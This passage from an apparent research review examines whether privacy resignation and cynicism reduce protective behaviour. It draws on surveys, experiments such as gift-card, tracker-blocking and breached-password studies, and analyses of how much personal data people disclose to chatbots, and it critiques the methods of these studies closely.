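Analysts can reach different answers from the same data. Masur (2023), in *Understanding the effects of conceptual and analytical choices*, ran a specification curve analysis on representative surveys of the 27 EU member states from 2011, 2015 and 2019, with roughly 9,000 to 11,400 people in each. This means running every reasonable version of an analysis and looking at the whole range of results. Three measures of concern, four sets of control variables and five age groups, for example, would give 60 versions.

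Whether worried people disclosed less depended on how Masur measured concern, which other traits the analysis took into account, and the people's age. A researcher could therefore find a privacy paradox or not, depending on which defensible options they chose. The link between concern and the use of social media privacy settings was more consistent, and it was stronger among younger people and grew over the years.

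Masur and Ranzini later repeated three well-known studies of online disclosure as closely as they could. About two-thirds of the effects were significant and in the same direction as in the originals, but the link between concern and disclosure reversed, and people who were more concerned shared more. Perhaps sharing more gives people more to worry about.

A survey that questions the same people several times can partly avoid this problem. *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media* (Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, 2026) describes a three-wave survey by Dienlin, Masur and Trepte. People who worried more than others shared less, and people also shared less at times when they worried more than before. The second finding is more useful because it compares each person with herself, so lasting differences between people, such as education, can't explain it.

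### Fatigue and the four parts of cynicism

An early study by Choi and colleagues surveyed 324 internet users about privacy fatigue, which is closely related to resignation. It found that fatigue had a stronger effect than concern on their privacy behaviour, which included disengaging from protection altogether. The study treated exhaustion and cynicism as parts of fatigue, so it offers little evidence about which of them makes people less likely to protect themselves.

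Lutz and colleagues surveyed 1,008 internet users in Germany in 2017, with separate questions for mistrust, uncertainty, powerlessness and resignation. Powerlessness was the most common of the four and resignation the least. They defined resignation as the feeling that protection is futile, which is narrower than Draper and Turow's definition. Someone who fits Draper and Turow's definition would probably score high on powerlessness but might not on resignation.

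*Paradox or Cynicism*, a master's thesis by Hrastović (2022), sets out the German results. Of mistrust, uncertainty, powerlessness and resignation, only resignation predicted how much people protected themselves, with more resigned people doing less. Concern went with more protection, as in most other surveys. Concerned people were also more mistrustful and uncertain and felt more powerless, but they were no more resigned. It seems most worried Germans felt they had little power over their data but did not conclude that precautions were a waste of time.

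The survey is also relevant to Hoffmann and colleagues' doubts about skill. People with better internet skills felt less uncertain, powerless and resigned, but were just as mistrustful as others. People who had already suffered a privacy threat felt more uncertain, powerless and resigned, but again were no more or less mistrustful. Mistrust may come more from the news or companies' reputations than from personal experience.

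The model includes all four parts of cynicism at once, so the coefficient for powerlessness shows whether powerless people protect themselves less than others who are equally resigned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that powerlessness and resignation have a correlation of 0.5, and that their correlations with protection are −0.1 and −0.2 respectively. The model would then give resignation a coefficient of −0.2 and powerlessness exactly zero. The German result rules out an effect of powerlessness that bypasses resignation, or at least a large one. But powerlessness might still be where the process starts, because feeling powerless for long enough could make people resigned.

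A Korean survey found much the same among users of MyData, a scheme that combines personal data held by different companies. *A Study on Privacy Attitude and Protection Intent of MyData Users*, by Jung and Lee, used the same four parts of cynicism. Resigned users had less intention to protect themselves. More concerned users were more mistrustful and uncertain but less resigned. Jung and Lee conclude that resignation cancels out some of the effect of concern.

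The Korean study measured intentions, which are easy to form. But Baruh and colleagues found that privacy concern was related about equally strongly to intentions and to behavior, except for sharing information. The Korean result is therefore a reasonable guide to what people would report doing, though perhaps not to what they do.

In 2023 Masur registered *Revisiting the role of privacy cynicism in explaining privacy protection behavior*, a plan to repeat the German study with a new survey. Masur does not seem to have published the results, so the claim that resignation is the only harmful part of cynicism still depends mainly on one German survey and a Korean study of intentions.

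### When worried people are also cynical

Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that cynicism would weaken the effect of worry, so that worried cynics would do little more to protect their privacy than unworried cynics. Two American surveys tested versions of this prediction with the same short cynicism scale and got opposite results.

Van Ooijen, Segijn and Opree (2024) surveyed 993 people across the United States for *Privacy Cynicism and its Role in Privacy Decision-Making*. More cynical people protected their privacy less. Among less cynical people, those who felt more vulnerable to a data breach took more precautions, but among more cynical people, those who felt more vulnerable took fewer. Cynicism also changed how strongly people's precautions depended on how burdensome they found protection, whether they thought protection worked, and what they gained by disclosing data.

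Between February and April 2023, Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,398 American adults who used social media. They asked separately about privacy from other people, where precautions included limiting posts to certain contacts, and privacy from institutions, where precautions included not posting things that the police or government might object to. The table gives the correlation between each attitude and the matching precautions.

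| Attitude | Precautions against other people | Precautions against institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Confidence in protecting oneself | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Seeing benefits in sharing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Cynicism | 0.08 | −0.02 |

More concerned people took more precautions of both kinds. Solove's argument left open whether general concern is reflected in a person's behavior as a whole, even when it fails to predict any single decision. This finding suggests that it is, though modestly. On a scale from 1 (never taking precautions) to 5 (always), someone with little concern about institutions (2 out of 7) would score about 2.0, and someone with a great deal (6 out of 7) about 2.7.

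Wang and colleagues cite the psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer, who argue that small effects can add up over time. That argument is weaker here because people reported how often they took precautions in general, so their answers already covered many occasions.

More cynical people took slightly more precautions against other users, but cynicism had almost no relation to precautions against institutions. In both cases, the link between worry and precautions was stronger among more cynical people. The next table shows this for precautions against institutions, on the same scale from 1 to 5. The figures are approximate, come from the published coefficients, and compare people one standard deviation above and below the average.

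| | Less worried | More worried |
|---|---|---|
| Less cynical | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| More cynical | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Worried cynics did slightly more to protect their privacy than worried people who were not cynical, the reverse of what Hoffmann and colleagues predicted. The difference is about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so it would hardly matter in practice. More importantly, cynicism did not have the large weakening effect on the link between worry and protective behaviour that the theory depends on.

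The cynicism scale may explain this surprising result, because one of its three statements was "I am not particularly motivated to protect my private information online." Someone who never cared about privacy could agree with that as readily as someone who has given up. Indifferent people would then make up much of the group that was cynical, unworried and did least to protect its privacy. This is a guess, but it fits another odd result. People who scored high on cynicism were also more confident that they could protect their privacy from institutions (a correlation of 0.33), whereas people who feel helpless should be less confident. Wang and colleagues suggest that some people may lack motivation because they already feel confident.

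The two American surveys also differed in other ways that could explain their results. Van Ooijen and colleagues asked about the internet in general and about feeling vulnerable, whereas Wang and colleagues asked about social media and about concern. Someone can feel vulnerable to a breach without being upset by it. On social media, a cynic can also protect herself without trusting the company by saying less, as some of Chiu and Foote's AI companion users did.

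Wang and colleagues recruited their sample from an opt-in online panel and designed it to include many people from different ethnic groups, so it isn't nationally representative. Van Ooijen and colleagues' evidence better reflects the national population, but because the two results conflict, neither is strong evidence on its own.

### Thinking that a precaution works

Resigned people mainly doubt that precautions work, rather than their own ability to take them. Researchers call the belief that a precaution would work response efficacy, and the belief that one can take it self-efficacy.

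Boerman, Kruikemeier and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Insights From Panel Data*, surveyed 928 Dutch people in two waves. Participants considered the collection and use of their data a severe problem that could affect them, yet they protected themselves rarely to occasionally, mostly by deleting cookies and browser history or declining cookies. They had confidence in some of these measures (response efficacy) but little in their own ability (self-efficacy). According to Wang and colleagues, response efficacy predicted whether participants took precautions, while self-efficacy did not.

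This finding is some of the best support for the resignation theory because it concerns the belief the theory depends on, which is whether protective measures work. A user who thinks a chatbot company will ignore her training setting has low response efficacy, however good she is with computers. The finding also suggests that showing people how to find a setting will do less to encourage its use than persuading them that it works.

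Wang and colleagues also tested self-efficacy and concluded that it didn't reliably strengthen the link between concern and precautions for either kind of privacy. The evidence is less clear, because for privacy from other people, its effect was as large and as precisely estimated as an effect of perceived benefits that they did accept. Both effects were tiny. The earlier studies they review also conflict. In one, confident social media users acted more on their concerns, but in another, confident smart speaker users acted less on the risks they saw, perhaps because they underestimated those risks.

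Self-efficacy was still directly associated with taking precautions, about as strongly as concern was. But the questions partly mixed people's confidence in their own skills with their beliefs about whether tracking can be avoided. One asked whether people felt confident they could use social media without advertisers or the government tracking them, and a skilled user who thinks tracking is unavoidable would have to say no.

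### Knowledge can point both ways

Respi, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Cynicism, Not Higher Literacy, Promotes Protective Behavior*, studied how education relates to privacy protection among 3,156 Italian internet users. More educated people knew more about privacy and were less cynical. Lower cynicism was associated with more protection, as expected, but greater knowledge was associated with less. The effect through knowledge was larger, so overall the more educated protected themselves moderately less.

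The Italian finding contradicts Baruh and colleagues and Pew's American survey, which both found that people with more privacy knowledge took more protective measures. The Italian result may depend on which precautions the survey counted, since experts may skip steps they know are useless and take others the questionnaire left out. Or well-informed Italians may think the risk is small. Respi and colleagues call privacy an exception to the usual pattern, in which education helps people get more out of the internet.

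The paper's title says that lower cynicism "promotes" protection, a stronger claim than a survey of this kind can support. Still, the finding weighs against the common remedy of teaching people how companies collect data. If knowledge and cynicism have opposing effects on protection, a course like that could leave people's behaviour unchanged, or make it worse, while making them sound better prepared.

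### Chatbot users who doubt the controls

Few studies have measured cynicism and protection together among chatbot users. The closest evidence on AI used to come from voice assistants, and it was mixed. Wang and colleagues cite two surveys. In one, people worried about smart speakers were more likely to switch them off for private conversations or delete recordings. In the other, worried users of AI voice assistants disclosed no less than other users.

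*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) asked chatbot users how privacy controls would affect what they told the chatbot. Of about 354 participants, 121 (34%) doubted that the controls would work as promised. One wrote of a deletion option, "I would still wonder if it's actually deleted," and added that the option would not make them much more willing to use the chatbot. Another feared that the company might use their information even if they refused.

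About a third of the 354 people in the study doubted that the controls work, and about a third said that controls would let them be more honest with the chatbot. Forty people said both. The study's interpretation is that better evidence that the controls work would win these people over. That may be right, but about 39 people would be expected to give both answers if the two were unrelated. Doubters seem to have been about as likely as anyone else to say they would open up.

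If so, people can respond to a control even when they doubt it works. A user might tell a chatbot more because it has a delete button, even while suspecting that the button does nothing, and she would then be more exposed than if there were no button. But the counts come from what participants chose to mention, and some who didn't mention doubts may have had them.

### Scales that ask about the behavior itself

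A survey can show a link between resignation and inaction because its questions about the two overlap. The statement about not being motivated to protect one's information is meant to measure an attitude, but it is close to a report of behaviour, so people who seldom take precautions will naturally agree with it.

A single question that overlaps with protective behaviour can make a whole cynicism scale correlate with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scale has three questions, which correlate with one another at 0.5. Two ask whether protection is futile, and their answers don't correlate with how much people protect themselves. The third asks whether people are motivated to protect themselves, and it correlates with protection at −0.4. The whole scale would then correlate with protection at −0.16. A researcher could publish that as evidence that cynicism lowers protection, although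 believing that protection is futile made no difference.

The problem affects the field's main findings. Choi and colleagues designed the scale that van Ooijen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues later used. They were partly trying to explain disengagement, which is hard to tell apart from a lack of motivation. Wang and colleagues also note that the scale's questions closely resemble those Lutz and colleagues used to measure resignation. So resignation, the one part of cynicism that predicted less protection in Germany, may also be the part whose questions come closest to asking whether people bother to protect their privacy.

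Questions that avoid the overlap tend to give weaker results. The Annenberg questions about control didn't mention precautions, and in 2015 the answers had no relation to accepting a supermarket discount. Overlap can't fully explain the differences between studies, because Wang and colleagues used the overlapping scale and found almost no link with precautions against institutions. Still, because of the overlap, researchers should measure response efficacy by asking what people expect particular steps to do, with items such as "If I turned off training, the company would stop using my chats." People can answer such questions whether or not they have touched the setting.

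Studies also differ in what they mean by cynicism. *Warmth and competence in affective companion virtual humans*, a study of AI companions, traces it either to the belief that breaches are unavoidable or to a trade-off of personal information for services. Someone who makes that trade-off would be a trader under the privacy calculus, so counting them as cynical would blur the distinction the research is meant to draw.

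### Small samples and remembered behavior

*Online Privacy Fatigue*, the review of 23 studies, found that none of the quantitative ones reported a power analysis, which estimates in advance how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Studies using one common statistical technique had 383 participants on average.

A study of 383 people can detect a correlation of about 0.14 four times out of five. Wang and colleagues found that cynicism changed the link between worry and precautions by only about 0.07, and detecting an effect that small reliably takes around 1,600 people. A study of 383 would miss it about three times in four, and the result would be significant only if chance had inflated the estimate to 0.10 or more. Published effects from small studies are therefore likely to be too large, and it is unsurprising that these studies disagree.

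Most of these studies also rely on people's own accounts of what they do. People may exaggerate their precautions to seem sensible, or forget the ones that have become habits. Cynics may play theirs down because they think precautions achieve nothing. Some steps may have nothing to do with privacy, such as clearing cookies to fix a website that won't load. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which would make unrelated answers rise together. This may partly explain why cynical people in Wang and colleagues' survey were also more confident and saw more benefits in sharing.

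Heavy use could have a similar effect. Someone who spends hours a day on social media sees more benefit in it and has more occasions to block people and hide posts. That may be why those who saw more benefits also took more precautions, which the privacy calculus would not predict.

### Which comes first

People may first do nothing to protect their privacy and then become resigned as an excuse, a possibility that Hoffmann and colleagues' theory allows. A one-time survey can't distinguish this from resignation causing the inaction.

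Researchers have long disagreed about whether certain factors cause privacy concern or result from it. *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, a set of meta-analyses covering 305 papers, found six factors that some researchers had proposed as causes and others as consequences.

Differences in skill, which the German survey linked to resignation, could also produce the whole pattern. If skill had a correlation of −0.3 with resignation and 0.4 with protection, and nothing else connected the two, resignation and protection would have a correlation of −0.12. Researchers can adjust for skill if they measure it well, but they usually have only people's ratings of their own skills. Wang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education and income, which would remove only part of the effect of skill.

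A panel survey could help show whether resignation or a lack of precautions comes first. Researchers would ask the same people about their resignation and their precautions in, say, January and July. They would then compare people who took the same number of precautions in January but differed in how resigned they were. If the more resigned had cut back more by July, resignation probably came first. Researchers would also compare people who were equally resigned in January, to see whether those who took fewer precautions had become more resigned by July.

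Dienlin and colleagues' three-wave study used this kind of design to study worry, but nobody seems to have used it to study resignation. The Chinese interviews come closest, but they were three years apart and covered only 25 people. Chatbot users would be good subjects for a panel, since they are still forming their opinions of the companies and a researcher could ask them in each wave to check whether the setting that allows training on their chats was on.

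## Experiments on giving up data and on restoring a sense of control

An experiment, unlike a panel survey, could show whether resignation causes inaction or only precedes it. If a researcher randomly assigns people to get a message, a price or a privacy tool, the groups should be alike in everything else, including skill. Many experiments have tested what people will give up their data for, but most of their results fit resignation about as well as they fit rival explanations. A few have tried to give people more control or confidence. In one, Dutch adults who were taught to block online trackers reported blocking more of them, but the study did not show that the lessons made anyone less resigned.

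### Friends' email addresses for a pizza

In 2014 a student project at MIT offered undergraduates $100 each in bitcoin. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment built into this giveaway, which reached thousands of students. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students, chosen at random, a pizza to share with those friends. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy.

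The pizza experiment does little to distinguish the theories. The privacy calculus easily explains the result, because any harm was small and would fall mostly on the friends, but resignation predicts the same result.

The students also had to choose a wallet. Athey and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, and the order affected which wallet students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Explaining the privacy trade-offs more fully did not bring their choices closer to those preferences, which counts against Cofone's hope that clearer information would help. Both a student in a hurry and a resigned student who thought every wallet leaked data would pick the easiest option.

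Students gave up privacy more readily after reading reassuring but irrelevant information. This result fits resignation less well, because reassurance can only sway people who are holding something back, so at least some of these students still thought they had privacy to protect.

### Keeping privacy and buying it

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) describes an experiment at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, where research assistants offered women a gift card for filling in a short survey about spending. Of the 349 who took part, about 320 came back for their card. Most of them had to choose between a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous and a $12 card that linked the purchases to their names. The researchers randomly varied how they presented this choice to each shopper.

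| How the shopper met the choice | Ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Already held the anonymous card and could swap it | 52% (37 of 71) |
| Held neither, and read about the anonymous card first | 42% (35 of 83) |
| Held neither, and read about the identified card first | 27% (16 of 60) |
| Already held the identified card and could swap it | 10% (6 of 62) |

The shoppers understood the offer. When a fifth group could have a card that was both anonymous and worth $2 more, 96% took it.

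If each woman had a fixed price for her privacy, the four percentages in the table should have been about the same. Instead, roughly 42 of every 100 shoppers seem to have chosen based on the card they already held. Economists call this the endowment effect. People demand more to give up something than they would pay to get it, probably because they feel losses more strongly than gains.

Acquisti and colleagues calculated that shoppers valued privacy about 5.5 times as highly when selling it as when buying it, compared with an average of 2.9 for ordinary goods. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because it assumes that each woman valued anonymity at either nothing or exactly $2. The $2 then cancels out, so the 5.5 is essentially 52% divided by 10%.

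Women who took the $12 identified card mostly said they wanted more money, and some said they didn't mind if people knew what they bought. Of those who chose anonymity, only one mentioned safety. The rest said things like "Didn't want to be linked." Women who gave up anonymity don't seem to have limited the card to everyday purchases such as groceries. All eight recorded purchases at the lingerie chain Victoria's Secret were on identified cards. About two-thirds of the cards in use were identified, so if eight different women made the purchases, this would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

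Acquisti and colleagues suggest a vicious circle that resembles resignation, in which people who feel they have less privacy value it less, sell it more cheaply and end up feeling they have less still. But the women holding identified cards had no reason to feel helpless, because they could get complete anonymity for $2 by dropping one card into a bin and taking another. The researchers varied what the women started with but did not try to change their belief that protection works. They also did not test whether a woman who sold her privacy once would sell it more cheaply the next time.

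Still, most chatbot users are in the position of the women with the $12 card, because they start out sharing their data. The gift card experiment suggests that far fewer of them would give something up to stop sharing it than would refuse a company's offer to buy it.

In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein asked 2,416 Americans about hypothetical payments and found a still wider gap. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but demanded $80 a month to allow access to it. Resignation could explain part of that gap, because there is little point in paying a company for a promise you don't believe. It is a weaker explanation for the $80, as it was for the ChatGPT users who would not trade their email for a $200 subscription. Some people, though, may have named a high price as a protest.

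### Students with the knowledge and the money

Barth, de Jong and colleagues (2019), in *Putting the privacy paradox to the test*, set out to rule out lack of knowledge and lack of money as explanations. They had technically skilled students choose, download and use a phone app, and gave them enough money to buy a paid one, since free versions often request more access to a phone than paid versions do. The students knew about the risks, yet privacy played no significant part in their choices. An app's function, appearance and price all mattered more.

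This is evidence against the idea that people would protect themselves if they understood the danger, at least when they want an app. It is weaker evidence about what the students were thinking. Barth and colleagues note that they may have weighed the risk and found the app worth it, or never thought about the risk while in the store. An expert might also have concluded that every app collects too much, and so had no privacy reason to prefer one to another. Since everyone in the study had both knowledge and money, it can't show how much difference either makes.

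These researchers changed prices, starting points and the order of lists, or held knowledge and money constant, but none of them manipulated resignation. To find out whether resignation stops people from acting, researchers would have to make people more or less resigned and then observe what they do.

### Fear of a threat and faith in a remedy

The most closely related research mostly draws on protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers set out in 1975 to explain how people respond to health warnings. According to the theory, people judge a threat by how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. They judge a remedy by whether it works, whether they could carry it out, and how much money, time and effort it would take. They protect themselves when they rate both the threat and the remedy highly.

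Resigned people see a serious threat but expect almost nothing from the remedy, so Rogers's theory, too, predicts that they would respond more to proof that a remedy works than to warnings. Rogers also expected people who see no way to protect themselves to feel helpless, so a warning without a remedy might make matters worse.

### Teaching people to block trackers

In *How Can We Increase Privacy Protection Behavior?*, Boerman, Strycharz and Smit (2023) tested three messages on a thousand Dutch adults in November 2020, then questioned 799 of them two weeks later and 465 two months later. They randomly assigned each person to one of every possible combination of the messages, from none to all three.

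- The threat message described sensitive profiles, lack of control over who holds what, and prices tailored to the individual.
- The training showed people, step by step, how to turn off personalized ads, accept only necessary cookies and install Ghostery, a browser add-on that blocks trackers. It praised them after each step and gave them a digital badge.
- The fatigue message acknowledged that people were probably tired of the subject and might doubt that protection helps. It then argued that the same three steps were simple and effective.

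The table shows how often people said they took steps to block tracking, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (always), where 2 means yearly and 3 monthly.

| Message | Before the study | Two weeks later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.08 | 2.13 | 2.24 |
| Threat only | 2.41 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Fatigue only | 1.86 | 2.28 | 2.11 |
| Training only | 2.10 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| All three | 2.28 | 3.11 | 2.89 |

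Compared with people who got no message, those who got only the training gained about 0.6 points in two weeks, and most of that gain remained two months later. The 0.6-point gain is roughly half the typical spread between people, a respectable effect for a few screens of instructions. When Boerman and colleagues compared everyone who got the training with everyone who did not, the advantage was smaller, about 0.4 points after two weeks and 0.3 two months later.

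Training also raised people's confidence by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and that increase lasted. Their belief that tracker blocking works initially rose by nearly half a point but had mostly faded two months later. They still reported blocking more, probably because a blocker keeps working once installed, whether or not the user still believes in it. Refusing cookies takes effort on every new website, and the effect of training on that wore off within two months. The switch that stops a chatbot from training on a user's chats is more like the blocker because it can be set once, so it may be enough to convince a doubtful user just long enough to find it.

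The threat message had little effect, probably because people were already worried. On average, they rated their own exposure at about 6 out of 7 and the seriousness of the problem at 5.6.

The fatigue message is the most relevant to resignation, but it did not achieve its main aim of reducing privacy fatigue. People who read it scored 3.8 out of 7 for privacy fatigue, and people who had not read it scored within a tenth of a point of that. The scale covers cynicism as well as exhaustion, so the message evidently did not persuade doubters that protection works. The trial therefore can't show what people would do if they became less resigned.

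Boerman and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining the fatigue message with training, because they found that the two together increased cookie rejection most in the short term. Their averages don't show this. Over two weeks, cookie rejection rose by 0.93 points with training alone, 0.76 with the fatigue message alone and 0.79 with both. The rise among people who saw only the fatigue message is also weak evidence that the message worked, because they began well below the group that saw nothing and ended level with it (3.44 against 3.40). They may have started low by chance.

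All these figures are self-reported. The researchers taught participants three precautions and then asked whether they had taken them, which encourages people to say yes. At two weeks, the researchers also showed all participants a shortened version of the message they had seen, so the two-month result came after a reminder. By the end, each of the eight groups had only about 60 people.

Even so, the training did better than lessons about how data collection works. Boerman and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by Strycharz and others in which technical and legal facts made adults see the threat as less serious, which indirectly made them less inclined to refuse cookies or personalization. Practical instruction seems to avoid this effect. The training also did better than would be expected from Boerman's earlier Dutch survey, which found that people's confidence in their own ability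 did not predict whether they took precautions.

### Changing a stolen password

For *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, Zou, Le and colleagues (2024) looked up the email addresses of American volunteers on Have I Been Pwned and told each person about one real breach that had exposed a password of theirs. More than four in five hadn't known about the breach. The researchers advised everyone to change the password and randomly chose who also read about the risks, who got instructions with an assurance that the change would work and take only minutes, and who got both.

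| What people read | Intended to change the password | Said two weeks later that they had |
|---|---|---|
| News of the breach and advice only | 58% | 23% |
| Plus the risks | 67% | 28% |
| Plus instructions | 63% | 27% |
| Plus both | 62% | 31% |

Both messages together raised the share of people who changed their password by about 8 points compared with the news and advice alone, or roughly one more person for every 12 who read them. Zou and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 1.54. About 45 people changed their password for every 100 who did not, compared with 29 per 100 in the group that got only the news and advice. The true ratio could plausibly lie between 1.04 and 2.27.

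That is weak evidence for an effect. A test across all four groups found no reliable difference, and the researchers did not adjust for making three comparisons with the control group, although they had announced this in advance. With an ordinary adjustment, the result would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The sample was also smaller than the 1,570 people they had calculated they needed. Of the 319 who said they had changed their password, only 77 sent a screenshot to prove it, even though they were offered an extra dollar.

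The gap between intention and action is the more reliable finding. In the whole sample, 63% meant to change the password and 27% said they had. Surveys that ask chatbot users how likely they are to review their privacy settings, like the one by Gumusel and colleagues, may overstate how many do so by a similar margin.

People who acted took only a day and a half on average. The study did not follow them beyond two weeks. A new password stays in place without further effort, but the messages don't seem to have started a habit, since about half the participants changed no passwords on their other accounts.

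Few of the common reasons people gave for doing nothing suggest resignation. People mostly said that they no longer used the account or didn't think they had one, and most account holders rated theirs as unimportant. But 86 people tried to get into their account and could not, because the site didn't recognize them or the reset email never came. Learned helplessness would predict that people who fail in this way ignore the next warning, but the study ended too soon to test this.

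The study also could not show whether news of a breach makes people more resigned, because everyone got the news. One result, though, is evidence against the simple version of the resignation theory. Describing the risks increased people's belief that a new password would help, while giving them instructions did not. Perhaps they did not see why they should change their password until they learned that thieves try a stolen one on hundreds of other accounts.

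### When control makes people careless

Restoring people's sense of control can lead them to disclose more. In experiments published in 2013, Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein gave some students more control over whether their answers would be published. Those students were more willing to answer sensitive questions, even though the control did not limit who could read a published answer or how they might use it. The researchers called this the control paradox. *The privacy and control paradoxes in the context of smartphone apps* reports a related result from two experiments. People's intention to install an app depended more on how important they thought it was than on their privacy concerns, especially if the app was important to them and they could choose exactly which data it would access.

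An experiment on resignation therefore has to record what people reveal as well as which settings they change.

In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, 41 people, mostly students and staff from computer science, answered ten questions from a chatbot and ten on a web form about their pet, their graduation or their morning routine. The researchers promised to anonymize everything and kept the conversations on their own machines, so that no AI company would see them. People wrote about 425 characters to the chatbot and 254 on the form, and they volunteered more detail than the chatbot had asked for. Some people who were careful about privacy elsewhere, and some with expert knowledge, were less guarded here. The experiment did not test whether the protections made people careless.

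Everyone received the guarantee, so the study has no comparison group to show what effect it had. The extra detail may come from talking to a chatbot instead of filling in a form. The questions were also not very sensitive, and someone who will tell a stranger her dog's name may still not mention her numb hand. One person declined to take part because the study made them uncomfortable, and the study can't show how a guarantee would affect people who leave before they hear it. The quotations in the paper, including the one earlier about whether the information could "be of any use to harm me", are versions that ChatGPT wrote from real answers to protect participants' privacy.

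### What a decisive test would look like

A better experiment would give some chatbot users a control that is real and easy to use, withhold it from others by lottery, and record what they do. The researchers would begin by asking whether people want to keep their chats out of training and whether they think a switch would achieve that. Among those who want it, they would compare three groups:

1. users whose switch stays where the company put it, several menus down;
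2. users who see the same switch, with a plain description, when they open the chatbot;
3. users who see the switch along with proof that it works, such as an outside auditor's check.

The theories predict different results here. If users who doubted the switch use it as readily as everyone else when shown it, ignorance or effort was holding them back. If they use it only after seeing proof that it works, resignation was stopping them. If even proof doesn't get them to use it, learned helplessness or cynicism is the better explanation. It might be worth adding a fourth group, in which people delete a conversation and then check that it is gone. The researchers would also have to ask again afterwards whether people thought the switch worked, because a message that doesn't change that belief, like the Dutch one about fatigue, can't show whether the belief affects what people do.

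Such a trial would have to be large. If 30% of doubters used the visible switch and proof raised this to 40%, the trial would need about 350 doubters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To show that proof raises use by 10 points more among doubters than among everyone else, it would need nearly 700 people in each of four groups, over ten times as many per group as the Dutch trial ended with.

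Chatbot companies could run this experiment most easily, because they can move the switch that turns off training and see who uses it. Outside researchers could run their own chatbot, but people may trust a university's switch more than OpenAI's, and the most important people to study are those who doubt that the switch works. Either way, the study should track users for several months, because someone who turns training off on the first day may turn it back on when prompted, or start telling the chatbot things she used to leave out.

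## What users do on live services

No one seems to have run a trial that would settle whether resignation stops people from protecting themselves, but researchers can study what people do on real services. They can see how much people disclose in chat logs, and what people choose on Apple's tracking prompt, where refusing takes one tap. They can't see the reasons for this behavior.

### How much people tell chatbots

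The fullest logs come from people who download their ChatGPT history and give it to researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people in the United States and four European countries, each of whom had held at least 100 conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled 35% of the conversations and 22% of the turns (a turn is one message and its reply) as containing personal data.

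Disclosure depended on the task. More than half of the conversations about mental health, job searches and drafting emails contained personal data. A chatbot can hardly write a job application without details about the applicant, so much of this disclosure was needed to get a useful answer. That fits the privacy calculus, but it also fits resignation, because a resigned user who needed the same letter would have disclosed the same details.

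*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) covers 1.24 million messages that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan sent to ChatGPT. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of them. Of the messages with personal information, a quarter concerned jobs or education and 12% concerned mood or personality. Only 2% contained personal identifiers, and another 2%, about 8,000 messages, contained account credentials. People may guard card numbers and passwords more closely than feelings, as Kwesi and colleagues' interviews suggested, or they may have little reason to give a chatbot a password.

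The totals depend heavily on definitions. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used logs from the same donors and found personal health data in 21% of 179,057 conversations, or about 38,000. Zaman and Garimella classified only about 23,000 messages as being about physical or mental health, fewer than one for each of those conversations. Both teams used the same AI model to label the text, so the likeliest reason for the difference is that Zaman and Hoque also counted diet, exercise and sleep habits. Zaman and Hoque rated about 3.6% of conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk, which is a better guide to how often people reveal something that could hurt them.

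Older evidence comes from WildChat, a free chatbot whose users agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (*Trust No Bot*, 2024) ran detection software on a sample and found names or other identifying details in over 70% of queries. But the software also flagged the names of fictional characters, and many people were using the chatbot to write stories. About 15% of queries touched on a sensitive topic such as drug use or sexual preferences. WildChat required no account, so some people may have felt anonymous.

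The lowest rate comes from chats that people had shared through public links. For *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected about 100,000 of these chats from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in August 2025, and their software found private data in 8.1% of them. They consider this a lower bound because people share only the chats they think are fine for others to see.

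Their accuracy check suggests that the software also missed a lot of private data. Experts read 200 of the conversations and found private data in 69 of the 83 that the software had flagged, but also in 31 of the 117 that it had not. If those 117 were typical of all the unflagged conversations, about 31% of the shared chats contained private data, close to Karnam and colleagues' 35%.

| Study | Whose chats | What it counted | Share |
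|---|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 heavy users who donated their histories | Personal data | 35% of conversations |
| Zaman and Garimella | Donors in four countries | Personal information | 34.5% of messages |
| Zaman and Hoque | The same donors | Personal health data | 21% of conversations |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Users of a free public chatbot | Identifying details, including fictional names | Over 70% of queries |
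| Mollaeefar and colleagues | People who had shared a link | Private data | 8.1% of conversations |

The software makes mistakes in the other studies too. GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched human judgment in 79% of the turns that Karnam and colleagues checked. Its 21% error rate is about as large as the share of turns it flagged, 22%, so the true share of turns with personal data could be well above or below 22%.

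The donors are also unusual. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for a person's conversations, and someone who worries about privacy would probably refuse to hand over years of chats for that. A resigned person might accept, reasoning that OpenAI already has them. Users who delete their sensitive chats would have had none of those left to donate. The logs therefore don't show how much a typical user discloses, or how much a typical resigned user does.

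### Whether people become less careful

If using a chatbot makes people resigned or trusting, they should disclose more over time. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of participants who disclosed something personal rose from 60–70% early in the data to over 90% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They suggest this may reflect growing trust.

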